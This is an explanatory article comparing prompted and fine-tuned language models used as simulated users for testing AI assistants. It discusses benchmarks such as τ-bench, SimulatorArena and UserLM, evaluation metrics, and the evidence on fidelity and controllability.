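# Prompted and fine-tuned language models as simulated users for testing AI assistants

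## What a simulated user is and how a language model is made into one

A user simulator is a program that writes the user's side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use simulators to measure how an assistant behaves, and they call that assistant the assistant under test. The simulator plays a customer, a student or a patient, the assistant answers as it would answer a person, and the developers score the result. Today the simulator is usually also a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next.

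A developer can make a language model play a user by describing the user in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model on real users' messages. The two methods produce noticeably different simulated users, and researchers disagree about which a tester should trust for which purposes.

### Why developers test in conversation

A fixed list of questions with known answers is easy to run and tests single questions well, but it does not work well for conversations. A user's next message depends on the assistant's last reply, so a recorded dialogue stops being a fair test once the assistant's reply differs from the recording. Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, give this as the reason static test sets are highly inaccurate for systems that help users complete tasks.

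Assistants also do worse when they receive information piece by piece. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split standard test instructions into fragments and revealed at most one per turn. Average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction given at the start to 65% with fragments, and even two-turn conversations showed a drop. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) made the same comparison with five models, and each lost 14 to 22 percentage points. The models' ranking on complete instructions did not match their ranking by points lost, so a developer cannot use the first to predict the second.

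Real people can also make an assistant's task harder. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK. Three models, all since superseded, named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the scenario directly. People who used the same models for help did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out information the model needed.

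Testing with people is slow and expensive. Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, paid 107 crowd workers $20 an hour to hold 909 conversations with nine assistants about mathematics problems and writing documents. The conversations took more than 20 minutes each and cost around $10,000 in total, or about $11 per conversation. Their simulators cost less than 3% of that. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, report that simulating the user in a customer-service conversation costs under two cents with one openly available model. A developer can afford to rerun the test after every change to the assistant at these prices. Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, describes a suite of 108 simulated users that costs $0.17 per run, which is cheap enough for daily use.

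Tests with people are also hard to repeat. A developer who compares this month's assistant with last month's needs comparable users both times, but a new group of workers may give higher ratings just because they are more generous. Dou and colleagues compared pairs of people who had written about the same topic with the same assistant, and found that 78.5% of the pairs disagreed in their rating of the interaction.

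### The loop

An online shop might want to test how its assistant handles a customer returning a pair of shoes. The tester first writes a task intent, which describes what the simulated user wants. Here, the shoes are too small, the customer wants a refund rather than another pair, and the order number is 48213. The tester then adds a persona, meaning lasting traits such as patience or expertise. There may also be rules of conduct, such as giving the order number only when the assistant asks for it and losing patience after the assistant's second mistake. Published templates are similar. For example, *SAGE* (2026), a benchmark for service agents, combines an intent such as a refund request with a personality such as "impatient", an order history and one of three levels of resistance.

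Only the simulator receives this description. If the assistant also had it, it could settle the matter without a conversation, and the test would no longer show whether it asks the right questions. The rule about the order number matters for the same reason. The simulators that Jain and Sandhu studied are given a similar standing instruction: "Wait for the agent to ask for specific information before providing it."

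Next the simulator writes an opening message and the assistant replies, first looking up the order if it has the tools to do so. The two programs then alternate, with the simulator producing each of its messages from the intent and the conversation so far. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) represents such a conversation as a sequence (c, u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₙ), where c is the intent, each u is a user message and each a is an assistant message. Every message depends on all the earlier ones, but only the user messages depend directly on c.

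Usually, the simulator can end the conversation by producing a special signal when the user has reached their goal or given up, and a turn limit ends it if the signal never comes. The limit varies with the task. Gul and colleagues allowed five user turns when training their simulator, while Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, allowed 30 for projects such as building a web app.

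The last step is scoring the assistant. In τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail tasks, a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state, which for the shoes would mean a refund on order 48213. In other tests, a second language model reads the conversation and rates the assistant. A careful tester also scores the simulator. One measure is coverage, the share of the intent's requirements that the simulated user conveys. If the simulator mentions only two of the shoe customer's three requirements (too small, refund, order number), coverage is two thirds, and a failed return may not be the assistant's fault.

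### History: simulators before language models

Programs have simulated users since the 1990s. In 1997 Eckert and colleagues proposed one that chose the user's next action from the system's last action, but it had no lasting goal to keep it consistent. In 2007 Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave the simulated user a goal in *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*. The user might want a central bar that serves beer, plus its name, address and phone number. The program turned each of these items into a pending act and stacked the acts in an "agenda", with a goodbye at the bottom. At every turn it took one or more acts off the top, and whatever the system said could add new ones. When the system in their sample dialogue offered a wine bar, the program added a correction to the top of the stack and used it next: "No, beer please!" The researchers trained a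 dialogue system on conversations with this simulator and tested it with 40 people, who completed 145 of 160 tasks. An agenda-based simulator follows its rules exactly, but someone has to write new rules for every new subject.

Neural simulators learned behaviour from recorded dialogues instead; *MUSE* (2026) cites examples from 2016 and 2018. They needed a lot of data, and *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that their behaviour was harder to explain. From 2023 researchers began to give a large language model a goal in plain English and let it talk. This required no rules and little data, but the models invented details and left goals unfinished. Sekulić, Terragni and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*, therefore fine-tuned one on 2,500 dialogues. On a public set of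 booking tasks, it completed 41% of its dialogues, compared with 35% for a prompted GPT-3.5. A hand-written agenda simulator, built with knowledge of the system it was talking to, completed 93%.

### From language model to user

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, much of it written by people. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, such as a complaint, a recipe or half of a chat. Further training turns the base model into an assistant model, which follows instructions and gives helpful answers. This second stage hinders simulation because it favours complete, well-organised and error-free prose. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) observe in *Flipping the Dialogue* that users seldom write like that.

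A prompted simulator is an assistant model instructed to play a user, with its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) left unchanged. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reproduces one such prompt, with instructions to reply only as the user would, stay in character, keep messages natural and concise, and send a fixed stop word once the goal is met. A description of the particular user follows. The tester can also include examples for the model to imitate, such as three messages from real customers. Dou and colleagues used no examples but wrote profiles with more than 25 attributes, such as message length, grammar and manner of giving feedback.

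A fine-tuned simulator has had its weights trained further so that it writes as users do. The basic technique is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given examples. For each message that a real customer wrote, the model receives the conversation up to that point and assigns a probability to each successive word of the actual message. Training then shifts the weights so that those probabilities rise. In symbols, it minimises

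−Σ log P(wordᵢ | earlier words of the message, conversation so far, description of the user)

with the sum running over the words of the user's messages. Veyret and colleagues did this with 87,677 technical-support chats from a telecommunications company, averaging 20 turns. Their models learned to play both customer and support agent, and in each training example only the turns of the role in question counted towards the sum, with the other side's turns serving as context. Naous and colleagues call the method "flipping the dialogue", because developers ordinarily train on the assistant's side.

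Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the simulator on scores instead of example answers. The simulator produces several candidate messages or whole conversations, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In a common variant, each candidate's weight in training is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so four candidates scoring 1, 1, 0 and 0 receive weights of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Developers tend to apply RL after SFT, to correct faults that remain after imitation. The scorer can reward anything the developer can measure, including whether the simulated customer held back the order number.

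The shoe return shows how the results can differ. These messages are invented and slightly exaggerated. A prompted simulator might open with: "Hello! I'd like to return a pair of shoes from order 48213, as they are unfortunately too small. Could you please help me get a refund?" It gives the order number before the assistant asks for it. The assistant makes its first mistake by offering an exchange, and the simulator replies: "Thank you for the suggestion, but I would prefer a refund." The assistant then makes its second mistake by opening the wrong order, and the simulated customer loses patience as instructed: "I must say I am becoming quite frustrated. Could you please check again? Thank you!"

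A fine-tuned simulator might begin with "hi need to send some shoes back". When the assistant asks for the order number, the simulator replies only "48213". The assistant offers an exchange, and the simulator writes "nvm ill take them to the shop" and ends the conversation. Many real customers would do the same. But the conversation ends before the second mistake or any mention of a refund, so the tester learns nothing about how the assistant treats a customer who has lost patience.

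Actual simulators show both patterns. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated customer who opens by giving a name, email address, order number and date, while a real one asks for help with a return "under Sarah". Gul and colleagues show a fine-tuned simulator that stops before conveying everything in its intent.

### Fidelity and controllability

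Fidelity is how closely simulated users behave like the real users they stand for. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) divides it into eight dimensions: users' aims, feedback, emotion, personal background and knowledge, and the length, complexity and errors of their messages. Zhou and colleagues measure fidelity separately for individual users and for the group as a whole. A thousand simulated customers may together show the right mix of short and long messages even though individual customers pursue goals that their real counterparts never had.

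Controllability is how reliably a tester's setting produces the requested behaviour and leaves other behaviour unchanged. A message can be perfectly lifelike and still fail here. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Speaks Louder*, give the case of an assistant that violates a stated constraint and a simulated user who accepts the answer instead of objecting. Some people would accept it, but a tester who wanted to see the assistant recover from an error has lost the test. They express the difference by splitting the choice of a message in two:

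P(message | conversation) = Σ P(act | conversation) × P(message | conversation, act)

An act here is something like supplying information, correcting a mistake or accepting an answer, and the sum runs over all possible acts. A simulator that only imitates users samples from the left-hand side, so the act is whatever users would do at that point. A controllable simulator lets the tester fix the act, and the model generates only the wording.

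The terms are not settled. Jain and Sandhu measure whether a simulator obeys its private instructions and call this "functional fidelity". They state that it is not human realism. The measure is closer to controllability.

Which property matters more depends on the question. If the shop wants to know what share of all returns its assistant handles correctly, it needs simulated customers who hold back information, misspell words and give up about as often as its real ones. It doesn't need to steer any single conversation. But Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, found that making a simulator more similar to users did not necessarily make it better at predicting how well a system would perform with them.

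Now suppose the shop worries about customers who volunteer nothing and snap after the second mistake, and that one customer in 200 is like this. A thousand conversations that faithfully represent the shop's customers would include about five of them. If the assistant fails such customers 20% of the time, an estimate from five conversations has a standard error of 18 percentage points and is nearly useless. A simulator that plays this customer on request can supply a thousand such conversations, which reduces the standard error to about 1.3 points. This targeted testing depends first on controllability. Fidelity still matters, because if the simulator plays a caricature of an impatient customer, the precise estimate won't apply to real ones. The rest of the simulated customer's behaviour must also stay the same. If making the customer more impatient also makes them vaguer about the refund,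 the tester cannot tell whether the assistant failed to handle the impatience or the vagueness.

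## The case for prompting

Suppose the online shop wanted to train a simulator on the one customer in 200 who volunteers no information and gets angry after the assistant's second mistake. It would need about 200,000 recorded conversations to find a thousand examples, and a new shop has no recordings. With a prompted simulator, the tester describes this customer in a few sentences and runs the test the same afternoon.

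The argument for prompting is strongest when there are few or no records to train on, as with unreleased products and situations that have not happened yet. Records can also become outdated. WildChat is a public collection of chats that researchers often use to train simulators. Its one-million-conversation version contains only exchanges with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024, and people may write differently to a newer assistant.

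Testers can also read a prompt, so when a simulated customer does something odd, they can often find the sentence responsible, change it and rerun the test within minutes. A fine-tuned simulator has no such sentence to edit, so correcting it usually requires new data and another round of training.

Advocates add that prompted simulators improve without extra work, because the same prompt works with next year's model. This is plausible for following long instructions, which newer models do better, but doubtful for resembling people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were reliably better simulators only within OpenAI's GPT series. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained assistants on conversations with simulated users. Replacing the prompted simulator's model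 with a newer one more than twice the size made no clear difference to the resulting assistant.

Prompting remains the usual method. *T1-Bench* (2026), a test of service agents, uses a simulated customer with a written goal and needs no person during the test.

### The simulated customer in τ-bench

Many of these tests follow the pattern set by *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which has 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. GPT-4 plays the customer, following a private instruction. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. She must raise both requests together. If the shop can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. The instruction ends: "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

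Under the general rules that follow, the customer writes one line at a time, paraphrases the instruction and reveals only what the current step requires. If the agent asks for an order number that isn't in the instruction, the customer must not invent one and should "just say you do not remember or have it".

Mei's preferences look fussy, but the scoring depends on them. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so the agent cannot do both. The bottle cost $54.04 and the exchange would save $41.64, which leaves the return as the only correct outcome. A program then computes

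r = r_action × r_output

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database matches the correct one exactly, and the second is 1 if the agent's messages contain both amounts. The conversation can take any route to that result, and nobody has to judge its quality. The score does miss some faults. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Mei to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass.

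Writing an instruction with only one correct outcome takes several attempts. If it doesn't name a payment method, for example, the customer may choose a different one in each trial. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote a draft, ran a conversation, read it and revised the draft until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every retail task more than 40 times and inspected those that the agent rarely or never solved. They still found, when they read 40 failed conversations, that four had failed because of typos or ambiguities in the customer's instruction, which they then corrected.

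The simulated customer's wording varies between trials, so a tester can also measure whether an agent succeeds consistently. If it succeeds in c of n trials at a task, the estimated chance that k trials all succeed is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over tasks, where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. An agent with six successes in eight trials scores 75% for k = 1 but only 15/28, or 54%, for k = 2. GPT-4o, the best agent in the 2024 experiments, solved 61% of retail tasks in a single trial. Its score for eight successes in a row was below 25%.

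Yao and colleagues concede that their simulated customer sometimes reasons badly or forgets things. In one case, it accepted a lamp the agent recommended without checking whether the lamp had the right features. They argue that real customers have limits too, and agents must cope with them. This defence works only if the simulator makes similar kinds of mistakes to people, about as often. Yao and colleagues did not test this, and later comparisons with people on the same tasks found large differences.

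The simulated customer in τ-bench can only talk. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, adds telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, as people do when a support agent guides them through a repair.

### Persona, timing and real messages

A tester can adjust several parts of the prompt besides the task intent, the simplest of which is the persona. Suh and colleagues drew one at random for each conversation from a list with entries such as "Be Impatient: Expect fast, to-the-point answers". Adding a line like this takes seconds, though it may change other aspects of the customer's behavior as well as their patience.

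Timing rules control what the simulated user holds back. In Dou and colleagues' writing tasks, the user has notes for a document and must share them "gradually, as you would in a natural conversation", which leaves the pace to the model. A rule tied to an event, like the one about the shoe customer's order number, is stricter, and a program can check whether the simulator followed it.

Message length is easy to adjust and makes a large difference. Dou and colleagues took the shortest and longest message from a real person's conversation, widened the range slightly (3 to 43 words became 1 to 45) and put that range in the prompt. In maths tutoring, the simulator's average message shrank from 90 words to 21, compared with 16 for people. In the writing tasks, it shrank from 124 words to 31, compared with 33 for people.

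If the tester has some real user messages, the simulator can imitate them. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, gave a model five fragments at a time from public chat logs, such as "best team in the league", and had it rewrite the simulated user's message in that style. "I want to reserve a train for 2 people" might become "Book train, 2". Some safety testers instead give a base model many examples to continue.

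Another option is to start the conversation with a real user's first message, as in one of Suh and colleagues' simulators, which takes that message from WildChat and has the prompted model write the user's later ones. The assistant then receives a realistic range of requests and phrasings at the start, when it has the least information about the user. The later messages can still drift towards the model's own style, and the tester needs a log of real conversations whose opening messages suit the task.

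### A second model that checks each message

A model working from a single prompt has to sound like a customer, remember what it has already revealed, obey the rules and stop at the right moment, all at once. A generator-and-checker design splits the work, with one model writing the messages and others checking them. Shim and colleagues built such a simulator, drawing on an earlier two-model design called DuetSim.

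Their program splits the user's goal into small pieces, such as the day, the destination and the number of passengers. After each message, a tracking model marks which pieces the user has conveyed. If the simulator tries to end the conversation before conveying them all, another model adds the missing pieces to its message. Prompted customers also sometimes say "please go ahead and proceed with the booking" and leave in the same message, before the agent can book anything. When this happens, a separate checker deletes the stop signal so that the conversation continues.

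The design conveys goals reliably. The final check flagged only 37 of 1,230 conversations as incomplete, and 18 of those were false alarms, for instance because the checker did not connect "Wi-Fi" with "internet". Most of the other 19 lacked a detail that never became relevant, such as a second choice of flight when the first was available. The researchers reran flagged conversations until they passed.

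A checker that ensures the simulated user gives the assistant all the information it needs makes failures easier to interpret. But it also excludes a common kind of user, the one who leaves out necessary information, as people often did in Bean and colleagues' medical study. It is therefore unsuitable for measuring how often an assistant fails with forgetful people.

### Uncooperative users on request

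Shim and colleagues built the checker so that simulated users could be difficult without leaving the task unsolvable. From marketing research and chat logs they derived four kinds of behaviour, and wrote a procedure for each:

- **Requests for unavailable services.** A model compares the user's goal with the agent's list of functions and adds three wishes that the agent cannot fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking function has no seat option.
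- **Digressions.** A model invents small talk from a randomly chosen persona and merges it with the message the task requires. If the agent ignores the small talk, the user complains.
- **Impatience.** An outburst can follow when the agent reports a failure, or when it has all the information and still hasn't finished. Each such event makes one more likely. The user may insult, threaten or hurry the agent, and stays sarcastic afterwards.
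- **Incomplete messages.** The program shortens a message or cuts it off partway ("I want to res"). The tracker marks the lost information as unsent, so the user supplies it later.

They tested these users on five agents, with tasks from τ-bench and from MultiWOZ, a collection of booking dialogues. Digressions reduced success the most, by an average of 29% relative to cooperative users. Impatient users made every agent apologise more, which used up some of the 30 steps it had for the task.

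The experiment also compared these procedures with describing the behaviour in the prompt. With cooperative users on MultiWOZ, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in about 93% of conversations under either method. When the prompt described users as impatient and prone to incomplete messages, the assistant still succeeded in 92%. When the procedures produced the same two behaviours, success fell to 80%, although the users conveyed their goals about equally often. A tester who relied on the prompt description alone would have missed most of this drop.

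Because a harder test is not necessarily more realistic, Shim and colleagues asked people to compare pairs of conversations. These judges found the simulated users built with the procedures more realistic than the prompt-only simulator, which used a one-line description, about 70% of the time. No real customers took part, so the result doesn't show how closely either simulator resembles an angry person.

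### SimulatorArena

A prompted simulator can follow every instruction and still lead to a different judgment of an assistant than people would make. SimulatorArena provides the best evidence that the two judgments can agree. In that study, Dou and colleagues replayed conversations between people and assistants with a simulated user in the person's place.

The human data consists of 450 conversations about maths and 459 about writing. In the maths task, people chose a difficult problem and worked through it with an AI tutor. In the writing task, they answered at least six questions about what they wanted to say, then wrote an email or letter, a blog post or a creative piece with an assistant's help. Afterwards they rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

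GPT-4o then played each person. The plain prompt contained the task and any notes, and asked the model to think before writing. Richer prompts added parts of a profile that GPT-4o had extracted from the same person's real conversation:

- **Knowledge or preferences.** For maths, this graded the person's grasp of each concept from "knows well" to "not introduced". For writing, it listed preferences such as tone and how to sign off.
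- **Writing style.** This covered 12 attributes for maths and 15 for writing, including spelling, slang and sentence fragments.
- **Interaction style.** This covered 17 attributes for maths and 13 for writing, including message length, requests for clarification and reactions to suggestions.

To find attributes that mattered, the researchers had GPT-4o compare ten real conversations per task with simulated versions and list the differences.

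GPT-4o also rated the assistant in every simulated conversation. The table compares these ratings with the human ones using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Pairing each of the nine assistants with three difficulty levels, or with three document types, gives the 27 groups.

| Prompt | Maths: single conversations | Maths: 27 groups | Maths: 9 assistants | Writing: single conversations | Writing: 27 groups | Writing: 9 assistants |
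|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Plain, with length range | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Interaction style | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Full profile | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

Dou and colleagues emphasise the results for the 27 groups, where the best profile raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.77 in maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 in writing. Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the automatic rater. When GPT-4o rated the real people's conversations, its correlation with their own ratings was 0.83 in maths and 0.89 in writing. Replacing the person with a simulator therefore lowered the correlation slightly in maths and rather more in writing. The profiles also raised the correlation for the quality of the finished documents, from 0.70 to 0.81.

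A developer who only wants to rank maths tutors gains nothing from adding a profile, since the plain prompt already put the nine assistants in almost the same order as people did. For writing, no prompt in the table reproduced the human order, but people rated most of the assistants almost equally, with seven of the nine averaging between 8.45 and 8.82. Correlations for single conversations are low throughout, so a simulated user poorly predicts how a particular person would rate a particular conversation.

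For the writing groups, a single line about message length did as well as the full profile. The full profile predicted document quality better, but a tester with little time might reasonably start with the line about length.

The main weakness of this evidence is that each profile came from the conversation the simulator was about to replay, so it described how that person had behaved on the same task. The strongest result for prompting thus relied on real users' data, which prompting is supposed to make unnecessary. The developer of a new product has no such conversations, and the experiment doesn't show how well profiles of other people would work. Dou and colleagues later used a fixed set of these profiles to rank 18 assistants, including GPT-5, but did not collect new human ratings to check that ranking.

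### A helper in the role of a customer

The main objection to prompting is that a model trained to be a helpful assistant keeps behaving like one, because a prompt doesn't undo that training. For example, a model told to play a confused student still tends to write clearly.

One problem in SimulatorArena is to find pairs of numbers whose harmonic mean is 20. The real student began, "Hello, what is the definition of harmonic mean?" The student simulated by a model with a plain prompt began by stating the formula and asked for help with the algebra. Four messages later, it thanked the tutor warmly and wrote that it felt much more confident. A tutor that explains basic ideas badly could do well with such a simulated student.

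Defenders of prompting reply that each of these faults has a specific remedy. A length range shortens the messages, a timing rule stops the user from volunteering everything, and a procedure like Shim and colleagues' makes the user angry when the agent fails. An experiment by Suh and colleagues offers some support. They trained the same small assistant against different simulators and had other models judge its answers on 1,024 tasks from real conversations. The assistant trained with a plainly prompted simulator beat its untrained version 55% of the time. The figure was 60% with real opening messages and 61% with personas. More realistic prompting produced more useful simulated users, although a fine-tuned simulator reached 68%. The experiment was about training assistants, so it is only indirect evidence about testing them. In customer service, Zhou and colleagues found that the best prompted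 simulators resembled real customers more closely than four models specially trained to imitate people.

The reply has a limit, because a tester can only correct faults that someone has noticed. Dou and colleagues found many faults by comparing simulated messages with real ones, which again requires real users. Even known faults can be hard to correct together. With an interaction-style profile, the simulated student in the harmonic-mean problem asked shorter questions but still worked out the pairs correctly, whereas the real student was puzzled that both numbers could be 20. A profile can also describe gaps in knowledge, but when Dou and colleagues added knowledge and writing style to the maths profiles, the correlation for the 27 groups fell from 0.77 to 0.65, and the simulator followed the interaction traits less often. They conclude that the models struggled to satisfy so many requirements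 at once. Their simulator was a version of GPT-4o from May 2024, and a newer model might handle the longer profiles.

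## The case for fine-tuning on real users' messages

A fine-tuned model learns from real users' messages instead of a description of a user, so it can pick up habits that nobody has noticed or thought to describe.

### Why a good assistant makes a poor user

In October 2025, Naous and colleagues made the main argument for fine-tuning on real users' messages. Developers train assistants to be accommodating and to write polished prose. Users, however, write little because typing takes effort, and they need to be somewhat stubborn because a user who accepts every suggestion won't get what they want. In the researchers' tests, assistant models prompted to act as users often went back to acting as assistants.

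This suggests that a better assistant could be worse at simulating a user, and some results are consistent with this. In one test, the simulated user asks a question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer its own question in about 61% of these conversations, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in only 20%.

More capable assistants aren't consistently worse at simulating users, though. GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o-mini on three of the six tests in the study. Among newer models, Gul and colleagues found that 10.2% of GPT-5.6-Sol's conversations passed for a real user's, compared with 4.9% for the cheaper GPT-5.6-Luna. This was a lenient test, since a conversation passed if any one of three detectors judged it human. UserLM-8b, the fine-tuned simulator that Naous and colleagues released, has only 8 billion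 weights but passed 50.2% of the time. The safer conclusion is that more capable assistants still don't write like users.

### The UserLM recipe

Naous and colleagues began with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat. Many were near-copies from people running the same template with small changes, and one template accounted for 81,196 conversations. Removing the near-copies left 384,336. The researchers split these by user, so that nobody's messages appeared in both the training and test sets, and trained on about 90% of the conversations.

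GPT-4o summarised what the user wanted in each conversation, leaving out the details. In one conversation, the user asked whether a particular drug causes weight gain, whether antihistamines do, and then how much weight they could lose by giving up sugar for 40 days. The summary mentioned only strategies for losing weight and the effects of certain drugs.

This conversation yields four training examples. In the first, the model must produce the user's opening question from the summary alone. In the second and third, it also receives the conversation so far and must produce the user's next question. In the fourth, it receives the whole conversation and must produce a special end-of-conversation token, because the real user stopped there. Users typically leave without saying so, so without this token the logs would contain nothing to teach the model when to stop. A conversation with K user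 messages therefore gives K + 1 examples, and the full training set had just over a million examples.

The summary serves as the task intent. A high-level intent sets the subject and leaves the wording, order and pace to the model. If the intent contains everything the user said, the model can repeat it, and the simulator adds little. A model trained without an intent learns to write like a user, but a tester cannot direct it towards a subject. The researchers also trained versions without intents, and these predicted users' messages better when given an intent after training, but versions trained with intents improved more.

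This choice has a drawback for some tests. An intent such as "return a pair of shoes" has no order number, so the simulated customer must invent one, and the shop's assistant will not find it. A tester can add the number, but that makes the intent more detailed than the intents in the model's training data.

Naous and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Llama with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. Training the larger one took 227 hours on four graphics processors. They also applied the same training to the assistant versions of these models. The resulting simulators copied more words from the intent than those built from base models, and a detector of AI-written text recognised their text more easily. The earlier assistant training probably explains both differences.

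Fine-tuning may not need to start from a base model. Gul and colleagues fine-tuned an assistant version of Llama on a newer edition of WildChat, and 68.2% of the resulting model's conversations passed their test, a higher share than UserLM-8b's. They also left out conversations with only one user message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

### How well the model predicts real messages

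Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen. For N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

PPL = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

where xᵢ is the i-th token and P is the probability the model assigned to it. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as though it had chosen among four equally likely options each time. Lower is better.

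Naous and colleagues gave each model the user's high-level intent and measured its perplexity on users' messages from the WildChat test set and from PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations.

| Model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, base model | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama 8B, assistant model | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| Llama 1B, assistant model | 16.08 | 20.80 |
| UserLM-1b | 7.78 | 10.33 |
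| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

The WildChat result is unsurprising, because supervised fine-tuning reduces the quantity being measured on the same kind of data. PRISM is a better test, and UserLM-8b still has a large lead there. The larger UserLM predicted users better than the smaller one did, whereas the larger assistant model predicted them less well than the smaller assistant model.

However, perplexity is weak evidence of how a simulator behaves over a whole conversation, because it is measured on predictions that each follow a real person's earlier messages. In use, a simulator continues from its own messages, so any oddity in the second becomes part of the context for the third.

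### How the model behaves as a user

Naous and colleagues therefore ran six tests of behaviour. They instructed the prompted models to make occasional typos, avoid long messages and spread information over several turns, without overdoing any of it. They chose this prompt from several candidates, but it had no length range or personal profile like those that Dou and colleagues used. All figures in the table are percentages except the scores for ending the conversation, which run from 0 to 100.

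| Test | UserLM-8b | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of opening messages | 94.6 | 74.4 | 66.1 | 94.0 |
| Human-likeness according to Pangram | 80.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 90.2 |
| Words shared with the intent (lower is better) | 2.7 | 7.7 | 9.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation at the right point | 63.5 | 1.4 | 15.3 | – |
| Staying in the user's role | 94.0 | 38.9 | 80.2 | – |
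| Keeping to the original request | 94.7 | 71.0 | 88.7 | – |

To measure variety, the researchers took 2,000 opening messages from each simulator and compared the wording in pairs. UserLM-8b's openings were almost exactly as varied as those of real people. GPT-4o's were more alike, so a thousand customers simulated by GPT-4o would expose an assistant to less varied phrasing than a thousand real ones.

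Pangram is a commercial detector that estimates how likely it is that a person wrote a text. It rated 2,000 openings of 50 to 200 tokens from each simulator, which excludes the very short messages that many users send. Pangram was trained to recognise the way assistants write, so a high score may only show that a message doesn't sound like an assistant. Gul and colleagues later trained a detector to separate UserLM-8b's messages from real ones. On average, it gave UserLM-8b's conversations a 13% probability of being real. UserLM-8b's messages lack the most obvious signs of AI writing, but they still differ from real ones in recognisable ways.

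The shared-words test checks whether a simulator rephrases its intent or copies from it. To test endings, the researchers gave the models real conversations from PRISM and checked whether they produced the end token where the person had stopped. The F1 score combines the share of a model's endings that were correct with the share of real endings it found. GPT-4o scored 1.4 because it almost never stopped. UserLM-8b did far better, at 63.5, but still ended many conversations too early or too late.

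For the role test described above, the researchers used 2,000 multiple-choice questions and counted how often the simulator refrained from answering. In the other remaining test, the user asked a question such as who sang a particular song, and the assistant said it didn't know and suggested another subject, such as unusual musical instruments. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated user repeated the question or took up the suggestion.

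There are no human scores for these two tests, and people would probably not score perfectly. Some would guess at the answer, and some would be happy to hear about instruments. The results show that UserLM-8b is harder to distract than GPT-4o, which is useful to a tester, but they don't show that it is distracted as often as a person would be.

### An independent test with people

Suh and colleagues offer separate evidence for fine-tuning, using their own simulator trained on WildChat. They trained assistants against different simulators, then had both models and people judge the assistants. The 283 human participants completed writing tasks with the assistants. At each turn, they saw answers from two assistants and chose the one they preferred.

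In a study with people, participants preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the original, untrained assistant in 58.1% of comparisons. They preferred the assistant trained with a plainly prompted simulator to the original in 50.6%, no better than chance. When participants compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3% of the time. The study did not include the better prompts, which use personas or real opening messages. On automatically judged tasks, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also beat the one trained with a persona-prompted simulator, in 58.5% of comparisons. However, those tasks came from WildChat, which may have favoured the simulator trained on it.

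Larger fine-tuned simulators also produced better assistants, although size had not clearly helped prompted simulators. Fine-tuned simulators with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters produced assistants that beat the untrained assistant in 67.9%, 68.4% and 75.0% of automatic comparisons, respectively. Larger models apparently learn more about users from the same logs.

### DAUS and the value of a company's own records

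Sekulić and colleagues made their 2024 simulator, DAUS, by fine-tuning a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion weights on the records of one service. They used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights and so needs much less computing power than changing the whole model.

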